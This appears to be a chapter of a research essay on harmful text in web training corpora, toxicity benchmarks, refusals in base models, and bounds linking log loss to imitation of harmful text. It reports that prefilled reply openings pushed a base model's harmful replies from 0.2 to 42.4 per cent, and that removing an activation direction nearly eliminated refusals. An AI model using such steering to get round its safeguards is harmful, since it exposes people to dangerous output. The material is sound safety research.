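GPT-2's training text and C4 were both filtered. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, looked at Common Crawl itself, the archive C4 comes from. They took 1 per cent of the files in one release and kept 5.8 million pages after selecting by language.

Three hate speech detectors flagged similar shares of pages, but often not the same pages. A neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.24 per cent, an older statistical classifier flagged 4.02 per cent, and a list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38 per cent when a page had to contain at least three matches. The word list picked up racial slurs, the statistical classifier also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages that the neural network flagged were pornography that described violence against ethnic groups.

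The share of pages counted as containing harmful content depends on how many matches with the word list are required. Raising the threshold from one match to ten reduces the share from 17.78 to 1.16 per cent for hate speech and from 2.36 to 0.73 per cent for sexual content. A single match may come from a news report or a word with two meanings. Ten matches are better evidence, but a short hateful post may contain only two.

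Luccioni and Viviano also tested whether low log loss can identify acceptable pages. Developers sometimes train a small model on high-quality text such as Wikipedia, use it to calculate each web page's perplexity (the exponential of its log loss per token), and keep the pages with low perplexity. Luccioni and Viviano divided their pages into three equal groups by perplexity. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 0.08 per cent of the lowest group and 1.98 per cent of the highest. But the neural network flagged hate speech at about the same rate in both groups, on 5.77 per cent of pages in the lowest and 5.66 per cent in the highest.

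### FineWeb and other recent corpora

FineWeb is a newer, filtered version of Common Crawl for training language models. Mendu and colleagues took a million pages from each of FineWeb, C4 and Common Crawl, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni label each page as safe, topical or toxic.

| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all categories | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
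| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Topical, all categories | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

FineWeb's filters hardly changed the share of toxic content, but they changed its makeup. Sexual content fell by more than half compared with raw Common Crawl, while misinformation and self-inflicted harm increased. Filtering for quality removes many shopping pages, which leaves a higher proportion of news, health and law. Some health pages promote extreme dieting, so a corpus filtered for quality may contain more harmful advice.

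Self-inflicted harm is the largest toxic category in FineWeb, and its labels are the least reliable. The experts disagreed with 41 per cent of the judge's toxic labels in this category, and the test set contained only 12 pages that were actually toxic for self-inflicted harm. FineWeb's figure of 1.6 per cent could therefore be far off.

Over all categories, the judge did better. The experts agreed with 87 per cent of its toxic labels (its precision), and it found 79 per cent of the toxic pages (its recall). These figures allow a rough correction for FineWeb. Given the numbers of toxic and topical pages in the test set, they imply about 20 false alarms. If all of these were topical pages, the judge mislabelled about 9 per cent of the topical pages it saw. Roughly a tenth of FineWeb is topical, so false alarms would account for about 1 percentage point of the 3.9 per cent labelled toxic. Scaling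 up the remaining 2.9 per cent to include the toxic pages it missed gives 3.7 per cent. The two errors nearly cancel, but only if the judge makes them at the same rate on a million ordinary pages as on the test set.

The percentages from an audit like this depend on both the model and its instructions. Mendu and colleagues gave the same instructions to Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights, which found 23 per cent of the toxic test pages, and to a version of DeepSeek's R1, which found 3 per cent. They had written the instructions for GPT-4 Omni, so these results don't show that the other two models are worse at recognizing harm.

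The purpose of an audit matters too. Maini and colleagues scored FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for safety risk because they wanted to catch as much unsafe text as possible before training. They ran two classifiers and kept the higher score for each page, which misses less unsafe text but produces more false alarms. They also criticize developers who still filter new corpora with a toxicity classifier from 2019.

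For C4, Mendu and colleagues found more than three times the toxic share that Perspective gives at a threshold of 0.5. Their later audit counts misinformation, guides to crime and advice on self-harm, and uses a different judge, so the higher figure does not mean that the corpus got worse between 2021 and 2025. The percentages in this section do not show a trend over time, and no audit here gives a share for hazardous technical knowledge. Together, the audits indicate that a few per cent of a typical web corpus is harmful under a broad definition, and that ordinary filters leave much of it in place.

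### RealToxicityPrompts

A base model trained on such text should produce some of it. To measure how much, Gehman and colleagues drew 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText. Because toxic sentences are rare, they took 25,000 from each of four equal bands of the Perspective scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt for a model to continue. The prompts averaged about 12 tokens. About 22,000 of them were toxic by themselves and 77,000 were not.

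The models tested were GPT-1, GPT-2 small, GPT-3 and CTRL, a Salesforce model that accepts a label for the kind of text it should write. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more.

| Model | Training text | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 60% | 90% |
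| GPT-2 small | Web pages | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | Web pages, books, Wikipedia | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web label | Mixed | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia label | Mixed | 44% | 82% |

These percentages are high partly because each model generated 25 continuations per prompt. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's 48 per cent would correspond to 2.6 per cent of individual continuations. Prompts differ in risk, so the true average is higher, but it may still be small. Gehman and colleagues also report that the most toxic of GPT-2's 25 continuations scored 0.51 on average after non-toxic prompts and 0.75 after toxic ones.

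More than a third of the non-toxic prompts must have come from toxic sentences, since half of the original sentences scored at least 0.5 as a whole but less than a quarter of the prompts did. Usually the abuse was in the half that the researchers cut off. In those cases the original continuation was toxic, so a model faithful to web text should produce something toxic fairly often. Some prompts ended with an opening quotation mark or the words "full of", and anyone familiar with web text could guess that something toxic might follow. For 1,225 prompts, every model wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more.

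Gehman and colleagues also had each model generate 10,000 passages without a prompt, then calculated the highest toxicity score to expect in samples of different sizes. This expected maximum passed 0.5 within 100 passages for all the models and 0.9 within 1,000 for most of them. GPT-1, which was trained only on books, needed the fewest passages to reach high scores. Gehman and colleagues found correspondingly high toxicity in those books, which supports the point about novels.

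The unprompted results can be compared more directly with the corpora because every passage starts from the same point. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic passage in 33 per cent of groups of 25. Welbl and colleagues ran the same test on their C4 model and got 16 per cent. If the passages are independent, about 1.6 per cent of GPT-2's passages were toxic, compared with 0.7 per cent of the C4 model's. The more toxic corpus thus produced the more toxic model, as expected if the models are faithful to their training text. But the toxic share of documents differed by a factor of seven, while the toxic share of passages differed by a factor of only a little more than two. An exact match between these ratios would be surprising, since the two models also differ in size and design, and a toxic document may not be toxic in its first 20 tokens.

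### Continuations by newer base models

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are old models, and Perspective covers mainly abusive language. Mendu and colleagues built a newer test from 10,376 excerpts of web pages in their audit, covering all five of their categories. They ran it on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, with 1 to 27 billion weights. Each model continued each excerpt's opening for 200 tokens.

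On average, 26.7 per cent of the continuations were toxic, and the rates were fairly similar across the six models. The figure was 76 per cent after toxic openings and 12 per cent after safe or topical ones. One opening was a complaint that only the manufacturers of microwave ovens had studied their safety. The model generated the further claim that the manufacturers had no interest in the harm to food and health, which the judge counted as toxic because it spreads health misinformation. The sentence contains no abuse and is a natural continuation of the page.

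Mendu and colleagues had a language model choose where to cut each excerpt to make a toxic continuation as likely as possible, so neither percentage describes ordinary use. The 76 per cent figure may also include harmless continuations of hateful openings, because the judge read the opening and continuation together. The 12 per cent figure is more informative because in those cases the opening alone had not been labelled toxic.

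Maini and colleagues argue that researchers should test base models this way, by giving them text to complete, because safety tests for chatbots assume a model that answers questions. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that a base model, used as the baseline in an experiment with the training text, produced harmful text in only 9.89 per cent of cases on a set of completion tasks. Mendu and colleagues used different tasks and a different judge, so the gap between this rate and their 26.7 per cent does not show that one corpus is safer than the other.

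### Base models that refuse

Base models refuse harmful requests too often for the refusals to be accidental, so web text is not only a source of harm. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1, in a script format with labels for the user and the assistant. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of them, compared with 90 per cent for the chat versions. Both refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests.

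One explanation is that recent web text contains the output of chatbots. People have posted millions of conversations with ChatGPT since OpenAI released it in November 2022, and in many of them the assistant declines to help. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) checked the training text of Olmo 3, which is public, and found documents with paragraphs that begin with typical chatbot refusal phrases in both the pretraining and the midtraining text.

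A base model that refuses for this reason is as faithful to its corpus as one that insults people. Suppose that after a certain kind of request, half of the scripts in the corpus continue with a refusal and half with help. The faithful model refuses half the time. A model that helps with probability 0.99 has an excess loss of 1.61 nats in this context, and so does a model that refuses with probability 0.99. Pretraining would push both back towards one half, regardless of whether helping is right.

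Chatbot text can't be the whole explanation, though. LLaMA 1 trained on web pages from before ChatGPT, and it also refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. Kissane and colleagues found that in some of LLaMA 1's refusals, the model claimed incompetence, writing that it did not understand or could not help. A follow-up comment under their post reports that Pythia 12B, which trained on a public corpus from 2020, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests. When the prompt first described a polite and helpful AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them, again often by claiming incompetence.

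People also refused requests online before chatbots existed, and fiction writers put refusals into dialogue. The label "assistant" also affects what a base model predicts will come next. One reader of the post suggested that the model would predict less scrupulous replies from a "henchman". That fits the idea that a model predicts what a certain kind of character would write, but nobody in the discussion had traced the refusals of LLaMA 1 or Pythia to particular documents.

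Kissane and colleagues also calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, which gives a direction in activation space. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, adding this direction made the base model refuse more, and removing it nearly eliminated refusals. A direction calculated from the chat version also worked on the base version, so post-training apparently strengthened something the base model already had. In LLaMA 1, removing the direction did not stop the refusals.

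Google filtered Gemma 2's training text to reduce unsafe output, and according to its report, Qwen 2's pretraining data included synthetic text and instruction data. Kissane and colleagues added this to their limitations after a reader raised it. The refusals may therefore reflect what developers added to the corpus and removed from it, as well as what people posted. Either way, they would show fidelity to the pretraining distribution.

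The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how unstable these refusals are. They gave the seven-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 3 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sounded similar. In each run they supplied the first few tokens of the reply, and the model wrote the rest. Of the replies to unsafe requests, 0.2 per cent were harmful with one opening and 42.4 per cent with another that differed only in punctuation and spacing. An apologetic opening led the model to refuse safe requests as well, including one about stopping a computer program.

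Both rates can be faithful, because they belong to different contexts. The model's overall rate of harmful replies is an average over the ways it might begin a reply, weighted by how likely each one is. If it began nine replies in ten in the cautious way and one in ten in the compliant way, 4.4 per cent of its replies would be harmful. A single refusal rate for a base model therefore depends on the prompt as much as on the model.

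Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity with its activity on documents from the training text. After the apologetic opening, the model's activity became more similar to its activity on documents with refusals, which fits the idea that it learned the pattern from them. But the cautious and compliant openings both made its activity more similar to that on the same source, a collection of worked reasoning, so this comparison cannot explain why the two openings lead to different rates of harmful output. Wang and colleagues showed cause and effect for a habit of reasoning by retraining the model on edited text, but for refusals they showed only a similarity in activity.

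### Fidelity, sampling settings and judging errors

An output may be judged harmful because the model has matched its corpus, because of the way a program picks tokens, or because the judge made a mistake. The tests above do not separate these causes.

The effect of sampling is easy to calculate for the heated forum thread from earlier, where 60 per cent of replies are ordinary, 30 per cent are insults and 10 per cent are other continuations, if we assume that the model is perfectly faithful and each reply is a single token. Nucleus sampling, which Gehman and colleagues used, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, here 0.9, and rescales their probabilities. Wang and colleagues combined nucleus sampling with a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Mendu and colleagues always took the most likely token, as did Kissane and colleagues.

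| Method | Result for the faithful model |
|---|---|
| Sampling from the unchanged probabilities | 30% insults |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.9 | 33% insults |
| Temperature 0.6 | 23% insults |
| Always the most likely token | No insults |
| At least one insult in 25 unchanged samples | More than 99.9% |

Every row describes the same model. A researcher who saw only the last row would conclude that the model is almost certain to be abusive, while a researcher who always took the most likely token would conclude that it is polite.

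Toxicity classifiers make errors, and some of these depend on the length of the sample. Continuations of 20 tokens often stop in the middle of a word, and Welbl and colleagues point out that a classifier can mistake the fragment for a swear word. They recommend longer samples, on which Perspective agreed better with human raters. Perspective also gives high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mention minorities, such as "I'm a gay man", and to text in African American English. Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. In those that Welbl and colleagues collected, agreement between raters was 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

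Refusals are no easier to judge. Kissane and colleagues searched for common phrases at the start of a reply, which misses unusual refusals. Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge the whole reply, including the opening they had supplied. An apology at the start may have influenced the judge's verdict even when the tested model went on to help.

Some harmful output may also come from a lack of fidelity. A weak model that loses track of a conversation could insult somebody where few people would, and if a test counted only insults, this would look like evidence that the model had learned hostility from the web. A better test would pick random points in web documents and sample one continuation at each from the model's unmodified probabilities. The same judge would then label the model's continuation and the original for harmfulness, without knowing which was which. If the model matched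 its corpus, the rates of harmful content would be the same in both.

RealToxicityPrompts includes the original second half of each sentence, which makes such a comparison possible, although its sentences are far from a random sample. The toxicity classifier must also be equally accurate on web text and model output, and Perspective may not be. When Gehman and colleagues checked its labels by hand, they agreed with them for 88 of 100 web documents but only 80 of 100 passages by GPT-2.

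## How far low average loss fixes behaviour on rare harmful text

A model that matched web text exactly would also match its harmful parts. Actual models only come close, and log loss measures how close they come on average. If harmful text makes up a few per cent of the corpus, even a very low average loss only weakly constrains how the model continues that text. If it makes up one part in a thousand, the constraint practically disappears, and a low-loss model could continue such text much more politely or much more rudely than the web does. Base models do reproduce harmful text, but this has more to do with how training works than with the average loss it achieves.

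### Dividing the excess loss by the harmful share

Sort the contexts in the pretraining distribution into harmful ones, which make up a share α, and all others. A position in an abusive thread counts as harmful whatever token comes next. If the model's average excess loss is ε, then

ε = α × (excess loss in harmful contexts) + (1 − α) × (excess loss in other contexts)

Both excess losses are averages of KL divergences, so neither can be negative. The excess loss in harmful contexts is therefore largest when the model predicts everything else perfectly, which gives

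excess loss in harmful contexts ≤ ε/α

Audits usually label whole documents instead of contexts. The argument then needs a small correction, because a model can predict one group of documents better than the data distribution does by predicting the others worse. The polite model in the forum example does this with ordinary replies. Since probabilities add up to 1, the correction raises the limit by at most 1 nat per harmful document, which is negligible over hundreds of tokens.

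If ε is 0.05 nats per token and α is 4 per cent, close to the share of FineWeb that GPT-4 Omni classified as toxic, the limit is 0.05/0.04 = 1.25 nats per token. Converting this limit to total variation shows what it means for probabilities. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes, and it runs from 0 to 1. In the forum example, web text continues with an insult 30 per cent of the time and the polite model does so 1 per cent of the time, so the total variation between them is 0.29.

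By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats. If KL is 1.25 nats, total variation is at most √0.625, or about 0.79. The same limit applies to the average total variation over all harmful contexts when their average KL is 1.25 nats, because averaging the square roots of several numbers never gives more than the square root of the numbers' average.

A total variation of 0.79 allows a model's behaviour to differ greatly from web text. In a context where web text continues with an insult 30 per cent of the time, a model with an excess loss of at most 1.25 nats could produce insults anywhere from about 0.2 to 93 per cent of the time.

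If the average excess loss ε is 0.05 nats and the harmful share α of the corpus is 0.1 per cent, the average excess loss in harmful contexts is at most 50 nats. Pinsker's inequality then bounds total variation by 5, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. With the same ε, the bound becomes uninformative once α falls to 2.5 per cent, where the limit on excess loss is 2 nats. A model that guesses uniformly among 32,000 tokens has an excess loss of at most 10.4 nats, so if harmful contexts made up less than about 0.5 per cent of the corpus, a model could guess at random in all of them and still keep its average excess loss below 0.05 nats.

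An ε of 0.05 nats is also optimistic compared with the earlier figures for excess loss.

| Average excess loss (nats per token) | Limit if α = 4% | Limit if α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, the example above | 1.25 | 50 |
| 0.34, from the Chinchilla formula | 8.5 | 340 |
| 2.1, allowed by the compression bound | 52.5 | 2,100 |

These limits describe the worst case, in which all of the model's excess loss falls on harmful text. If a model with an ε of 0.05 spread its excess loss evenly, the excess in harmful contexts would also be 0.05 nats, and the total variation there would be at most 0.16. A developer cannot tell from the average which case applies, but can learn more by measuring log loss separately on new harmful documents. The entropy of those documents remains unknown, but comparing two models' losses on them shows which model is closer to the harmful part of the web.

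### A theorem about harmful prompts

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, use the same division by α to argue that well-trained models will mimic harmful text. They split a prompt into a concept, which is its subject (such as "tutorial on making a cake"), and a query, which is the wording around it (such as "Tell me how to"). The model's response, called an "explanation", is a whole passage instead of a single token.

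They assume that every sensible prompt has a true distribution over explanations, which pretraining teaches the model to imitate. Only a small fraction of all possible passages can occur as explanations of a given concept. The concept alone determines which passages can occur, while the query affects only their probabilities. A concept is harmful if, for every sensible query, the true distribution gives a harmful explanation with probability above a high threshold. In their theorem, α is the share of prompts in the source that have a harmful concept.

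The loss for a prompt is the total variation between the true distribution and the model's. Su and colleagues bound it with a PAC-Bayesian theorem, a relative of the compression theorem that applies to a probability distribution over models instead of one model. Besides the prior, it uses a posterior, which is the distribution over models after training. For n independent prompts, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

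G = √[(KL(posterior‖prior) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

If the posterior put all its weight on one model h, the KL term would be log(1/P(h)), and G would be the margin in the compression theorem for a loss between 0 and 1.

The expected loss is α times the loss on harmful prompts plus 1 − α times the loss on the others. Total variation is never negative, so

loss on harmful prompts ≤ (training loss + G)/α

When the right-hand side is small, the theorem strongly constrains the model's behaviour on harmful prompts. Suppose that the training loss and G add up to 0.01 and α is 4 per cent. The average total variation on harmful prompts is then at most 0.25. If the true distribution gives harmful explanations for these prompts at least 90 per cent of the time, the model must do so at least 65 per cent of the time on average. Su and colleagues conclude that, if the framework is valid, high-performing pretrained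 models will inevitably be susceptible to generating harmful behaviour found in their training text.

### How much the theorem establishes

Nobody can calculate the training loss in the bound, because it compares the model with the true distribution for each training prompt, and the corpus provides only samples from that distribution, often one per prompt. A developer can, however, calculate log loss from the text alone.

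Su and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to argue that pretraining reduces an upper bound on total variation by reducing log loss, so they expect the total variation to be small. But their explanations are long passages, and the KL divergence of a passage is the sum over its tokens. Pinsker's inequality becomes uninformative after 40 tokens at 0.05 nats per token, and after six tokens at 0.34 nats per token.

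Low log loss on the training text may also come from memorization. Suppose a prompt has a thousand equally likely explanations and the corpus contains one of them. A model that has memorized that explanation has zero log loss on the example, but its total variation distance from the true distribution is 0.999. G does not correct for this, because it covers the step from training prompts to new prompts, not from one sampled explanation to the full distribution.

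Su and colleagues call their bound non-vacuous, meaning that G is less than 1. For their estimate, they choose normal prior and posterior distributions that make the KL term equal to the number of weights. They assume between a million and a billion weights and more than ten billion prompts. With exactly ten billion prompts, G and its contribution to the bound on harmful prompts are as follows.

| Weights | G | G/α if α = 4% | G/α if α = 0.2% |
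|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.007 | 0.18 | 3.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.22 | 5.6 | 112 |

Since total variation cannot exceed 1, only the bound of 0.18 is informative, and even that leaves out the unknown training loss. The 0.2 per cent is the share of Llama 2's training documents that Meta labelled harmful. Su and colleagues consider it far too low, because Meta's classifier scored each line separately and averaged the scores. The lines about chemistry in a bomb-making guide would count as harmless and lower the guide's score. The true share is probably higher, and the audits of web corpora put it at a few per cent, but for a model with a billion weights the bound would be uninformative even at 20 per cent.

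The number of prompts is an assumption. Su and colleagues assume that the probability of a prompt falls steeply with the combined length of the prompt and an explanation, and that the number of explanations in the corpus grows with that length. In their main example, the shortest combination has 10 tokens, and each prompt takes up 272 tokens of the corpus on average. But the same formula implies an average combined length of about 14 tokens, which is too short for a theory about long passages. If the minimum were 100 tokens, each prompt would take up about 29,700 tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain about 340 million prompts. For a billion weights, G would be 1.2, so even the bound over all prompts would be vacuous.

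Dividing prompts into queries and concepts is also demanding. People write about bomb-making in manuals, news reports, court judgments and warnings. If a query such as "Explain the dangers of" usually leads to safe explanations, the concept does not meet the definition of harmful. Su and colleagues allow for this by moving part of the query into the concept whenever the query changes which explanations are possible, so "the dangers of bomb-making" becomes a separate, harmless concept. This keeps the framework consistent but makes α depend on how someone divides the prompts. Su and colleagues acknowledge that whether a concept is harmful depends on culture, law and social norms.

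The theorem therefore supports the claim that a model must imitate the harmful part of web text if its distance from web text is small enough relative to the harmful share. It does not show that any existing model is that close. When discussing the theorem, Su and colleagues draw the weaker conclusion that the model "can output explanations in the harmful set". This is true of any model with an ordinary output layer, which gives every token some probability.

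### What politeness costs

We can reverse the same arithmetic to find how much being polite increases a model's log loss. Suppose contexts like the heated forum thread make up one token in 10,000, counting each reply as one token. The polite model's excess loss in these contexts is 0.784 nats. If it predicts everything else perfectly, its average excess loss is 0.784/10,000, or about 0.00008 nats.

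The table also includes a model that almost never insults anyone and one that insults someone in most of its replies. All four models give "something else" its correct probability of 10 per cent.

| Model | Insults in heated threads | Excess loss there (nats) | Average excess over all text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Polite | 1% | 0.784 | 0.00008 |
| Extremely polite | 1 in a million | 3.54 | 0.00035 |
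| Abusive | 89% | 2.13 | 0.00021 |

Any of these models could have an excellent average loss. A test on 10,000 new documents has a guaranteed margin of about 0.26 bits, or 0.18 nats, so it could not certify a difference between them. The smoothing that the compression bounds require can add 0.01 nats to the loss on a token, more than a hundred times what the polite model's restraint adds to its average loss.

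A model can therefore have low average loss and still be restrained on rare topics, rather than reproducing what people write about them. It can also be more abusive than the web. The abusive model produces insults three times as often as they appear on the web, yet its loss is only 0.0002 nats higher. Log loss rules out only a probability of exactly zero for an insult that does occur, because the loss would then be infinite.

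Restraint raises average loss more when the model shows it in more contexts. If contexts like the heated thread made up 4 per cent of all tokens, the polite model's average loss would be 0.03 nats higher. That is more than half of the 0.05 nats in the earlier example, and a developer comparing two models on the same text might well notice it.

### Why training still favours reproduction

Base models could show more restraint on rare harmful text and still have a low average loss. One reason they don't is that each heated thread in the training data pushes them towards the web's proportion of insults as strongly as it would if such threads were common. Even one token in 10,000 amounts to 593 million tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's.

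Log loss contains no term for harm, so nothing in the objective steers a model away from reproducing harmful web text. Incomplete training or a failure to learn the pattern could make a base model polite in heated threads, but it could also make the model ruder than the web text.

Another reason is that rare harmful text shares most of its structure with common text. This is an inference from how networks learn, and neither the ε/α limit nor the theorem of Su and colleagues proves it. To predict an insult, a model has to infer who is speaking to whom, what they disagree about and how angry they are. It can learn to do this from novels, angry product reviews and reports of political quarrels, and then needs little extra information to continue a heated thread in the usual way. To predict polite replies in such a thread while still predicting angry dialogue in novels, it would have to learn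 an exception that raises its log loss.

Shared structure helps less with specific facts. A model can learn from cookery pages how a list of ingredients and steps usually looks, but not the right temperature for a dangerous chemical reaction. Kalai and Vempala's result that calibrated models must invent some facts is consistent with this. A base model may therefore reproduce the tone of rare harmful text more reliably than its technical content, so its instructions for making a poison could look right but contain errors.

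### Coverage instead of average loss

A response can be useful or dangerous even if it is unlikely. If a program samples a hundred responses and keeps the best one, a good response with a probability of 2 per cent will usually be among them. It therefore matters whether the model gives such responses enough probability to turn up, and average loss measures this poorly.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a different measure. For a prompt x and a complete response y, let p(y|x) be the probability under the data distribution and q(y|x) the model's probability. The model covers the response at level N if q is more than 1/N of p. Their measure is the share of responses that it fails to cover, when both prompts and responses come from the data:

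uncovered share at level N = probability that p(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N

A low uncovered share is good. In the heated thread, the polite model makes insults 30 times less likely than they are in web text, and gives every other reply at least the probability it has there. The model's uncovered share is 30 per cent at every level up to 30 and zero at higher levels.

KL divergence is the average of log p/q, whereas the uncovered share measures how often that quantity is large. Two models with the same KL divergence can therefore differ greatly in coverage. Suppose that in another context insults make up 5 per cent of replies, and that a model's KL divergence is 0.784 nats because it gives insults too little probability. Insults must then be about 17 million times less likely under the model than in web text. A hundred samples from the polite model have a 63 per cent chance of including an insult, but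 a hundred from this model would almost certainly include none.

Low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that for any N above e, about 2.72,

uncovered share at level N ≤ KL/(log N − 1)

The proof can use the same inequality that shows KL divergence is non-negative. Let X = log p/q. Then X + e^(−X) − 1 is never negative, and it is at least log N − 1 whenever the model fails to cover a response. Its average over the data is at most the KL divergence, because e^(−X) equals q/p, which averages at most 1. When log N exceeds 1, the share of uncovered responses is therefore at most the KL divergence divided by log N − 1. For the polite model at N = 30, this limit is 0.784/2.40, or 33 per cent, close to the true value of 30 per cent.

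The KL divergence of a response usually grows with its length. At 0.05 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens has a KL divergence of 5 nats. Guaranteeing an uncovered share of at most 10 per cent would then require more than 10²² samples. No one can draw that many, so if models are useful when programs draw a few dozen, their coverage must be much better than this limit suggests.

### What the coverage principle proves

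Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training can produce good coverage even when the KL divergence is large. In their very simple first example, a source gives one rare response with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a model learns only the frequencies in 1,000 examples. The rare response has a 90 per cent chance of never appearing, in which case the model gives it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model leaves only 0.01 per cent of the source's probability uncovered.

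The main theorem covers much more general sets of models. It assumes independent pairs of prompts and responses, a set of candidate models that includes the data distribution, and a training procedure that finds the candidate with the lowest log loss on the n training examples. For N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ and apart from constant factors, it states

uncovered share ≤ (1/log N) × (log M(r)/n + r) + [log M(c log N) + log 1/δ]/n

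Here c is a fixed constant, and M(r) is the number of reference models needed to have one within r of every candidate, measured by the largest difference in log probability. The inequality holds for every positive r, so one can choose the value that gives the tightest bound. The first term resembles an ordinary bound on how fast a model learns, except that it shrinks as N grows. The second term accounts for responses too rare to learn from the sample, like the one in the simple case. Neither term grows directly with the length of the response, although M can grow with it for some sets of models.

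The proof depends on log loss penalizing missing responses. On each training response that a model fails to cover, its loss is at least log N nats higher than the data distribution's. The model can offset only some of this on other responses, because its probabilities add up to 1. If it leaves too many responses uncovered, its total loss is higher than that of the data distribution. Since the data distribution is also a candidate, training would not have picked that model.

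Real pretraining does not meet these conditions. No one knows whether a transformer can represent the distribution of web text exactly, and training does not find the best possible weights. Chen and colleagues also study stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for adjusting weights step by step, in a simplified model with fixed features. The trained model's coverage can get worse as responses get longer, but suitably limiting the size of each step prevents this.

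One test of the idea used transformers that had to find paths through graphs, a task with a known true distribution. As the sequences grew from 8 to 24 steps, the final KL divergence rose in proportion, while the uncovered share at N = 16 stayed about the same. In another experiment, KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage got worse at some levels. The checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was not the one most likely to produce a correct path in several attempts. The setting is artificial, but it shows that lower log loss can come with worse results even on text from the training source.

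### Coverage and post-training

Coverage helps explain why post-training can get good behaviour from a model that seldom shows it. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. This works only if a good response is likely to be among them, and Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success. Reinforcement learning also depends on the model's own samples, since it can reward a good response only after the model has produced one. Chen and colleagues make a weaker case here, citing evidence that current methods can fail without coverage but noting that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unclear.

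Web text must contain the good responses. Suppose that 10 per cent of the responses in the data are correct and the model's uncovered share at level N/10 is 1 per cent. In the worst case, all the uncovered responses are correct, so the model fails to cover a tenth of the correct responses at level N. Best-of-N sampling can then lose about 10 percentage points of success. The factor of ten comes from dividing by the share of correct responses, just as the limit on harmful text comes from dividing by α.

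Chen and colleagues write about responses that people want, but their definition and proofs do not depend on this. A reward in their framework is a function that gives each response a 0 or a 1, and someone could give the 1 to harmful responses. A direct inference is that next-token training covers unwanted responses in the same way as wanted ones. If 10 per cent of the responses to some kind of prompt are harmful, the calculation in the last paragraph applies to them unchanged. Pretraining would then make a model easier to steer towards both help and harm. This does not show how much of the harmful part remains after post-training.

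The uncovered share is an average over prompts, so it constrains rare topics as weakly as average loss does. If the uncovered share is 1 per cent overall and 4 per cent of prompts are harmful, up to a quarter of the responses to harmful prompts may be uncovered. If only 0.5 per cent of prompts are harmful, all the responses to them may be uncovered. The theorem also assumes that prompts in later use come from the same distribution as those in training, which may not hold for people who deliberately choose prompts to get harmful output.

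The measure may understate what a model can produce, because it compares the probabilities of exact passages, and the same dangerous instructions can appear in many wordings. A model that assigns too little probability to every harmful page in its corpus could still be likely to give the same information in other words. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about reasoning tasks, where a model may need to cover only the correct answer, not any particular chain of reasoning.

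## Desired behaviour as a different target from web text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that developers train base models to predict web text because accurate prediction requires knowledge and reasoning, although they "don't ultimately want predictive models". They want desired behaviour, which here means that a stated judge approves of the model's responses to the requests it receives in deployment. Fidelity to web text can help produce such behaviour, but a model with lower log loss than another can still behave much worse.

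### Requests, standards and severity

Let h(x, y) be the harm, from 0 to 1, that a judge finds in response y to request x. A model's average harm is the mean of h(x, y) over users' requests and the model's responses, whereas log loss uses contexts and next tokens from the corpus.

The prompts a chatbot receives come from a different source than the web text it was trained on. People ask chatbots for things they would never post on a forum, and some phrase their requests to get harmful answers.

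The standard for outputs also differs. Log loss is lowest when the model gives an insult a probability equal to its frequency on the web. *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper on a large language model, observes that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be very problematic for an application. Log loss also scores the model's predictions of text that people wrote, whereas the judge scores responses that the model wrote. A vile remark that nobody on the web would make therefore hardly affects log loss, but it counts fully as harm whenever the model produces it.

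Finally, log loss weights errors by how often their contexts occur, whereas a measure of desired behaviour would weight them by how much damage they do. Suppose one model splits its probability evenly between the right and the wrong year for a film, and another does the same for the right and the wrong dose of a medicine. If the two contexts are equally common and the corpus is always correct, each error adds the same 0.693 nats to the loss, but only the wrong dose could kill somebody. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, argue that the rarest events deserve the most weight, because people already keep devastating events below a 1 per cent chance. A rise from one in a billion to 1 per cent should therefore worry us far more than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

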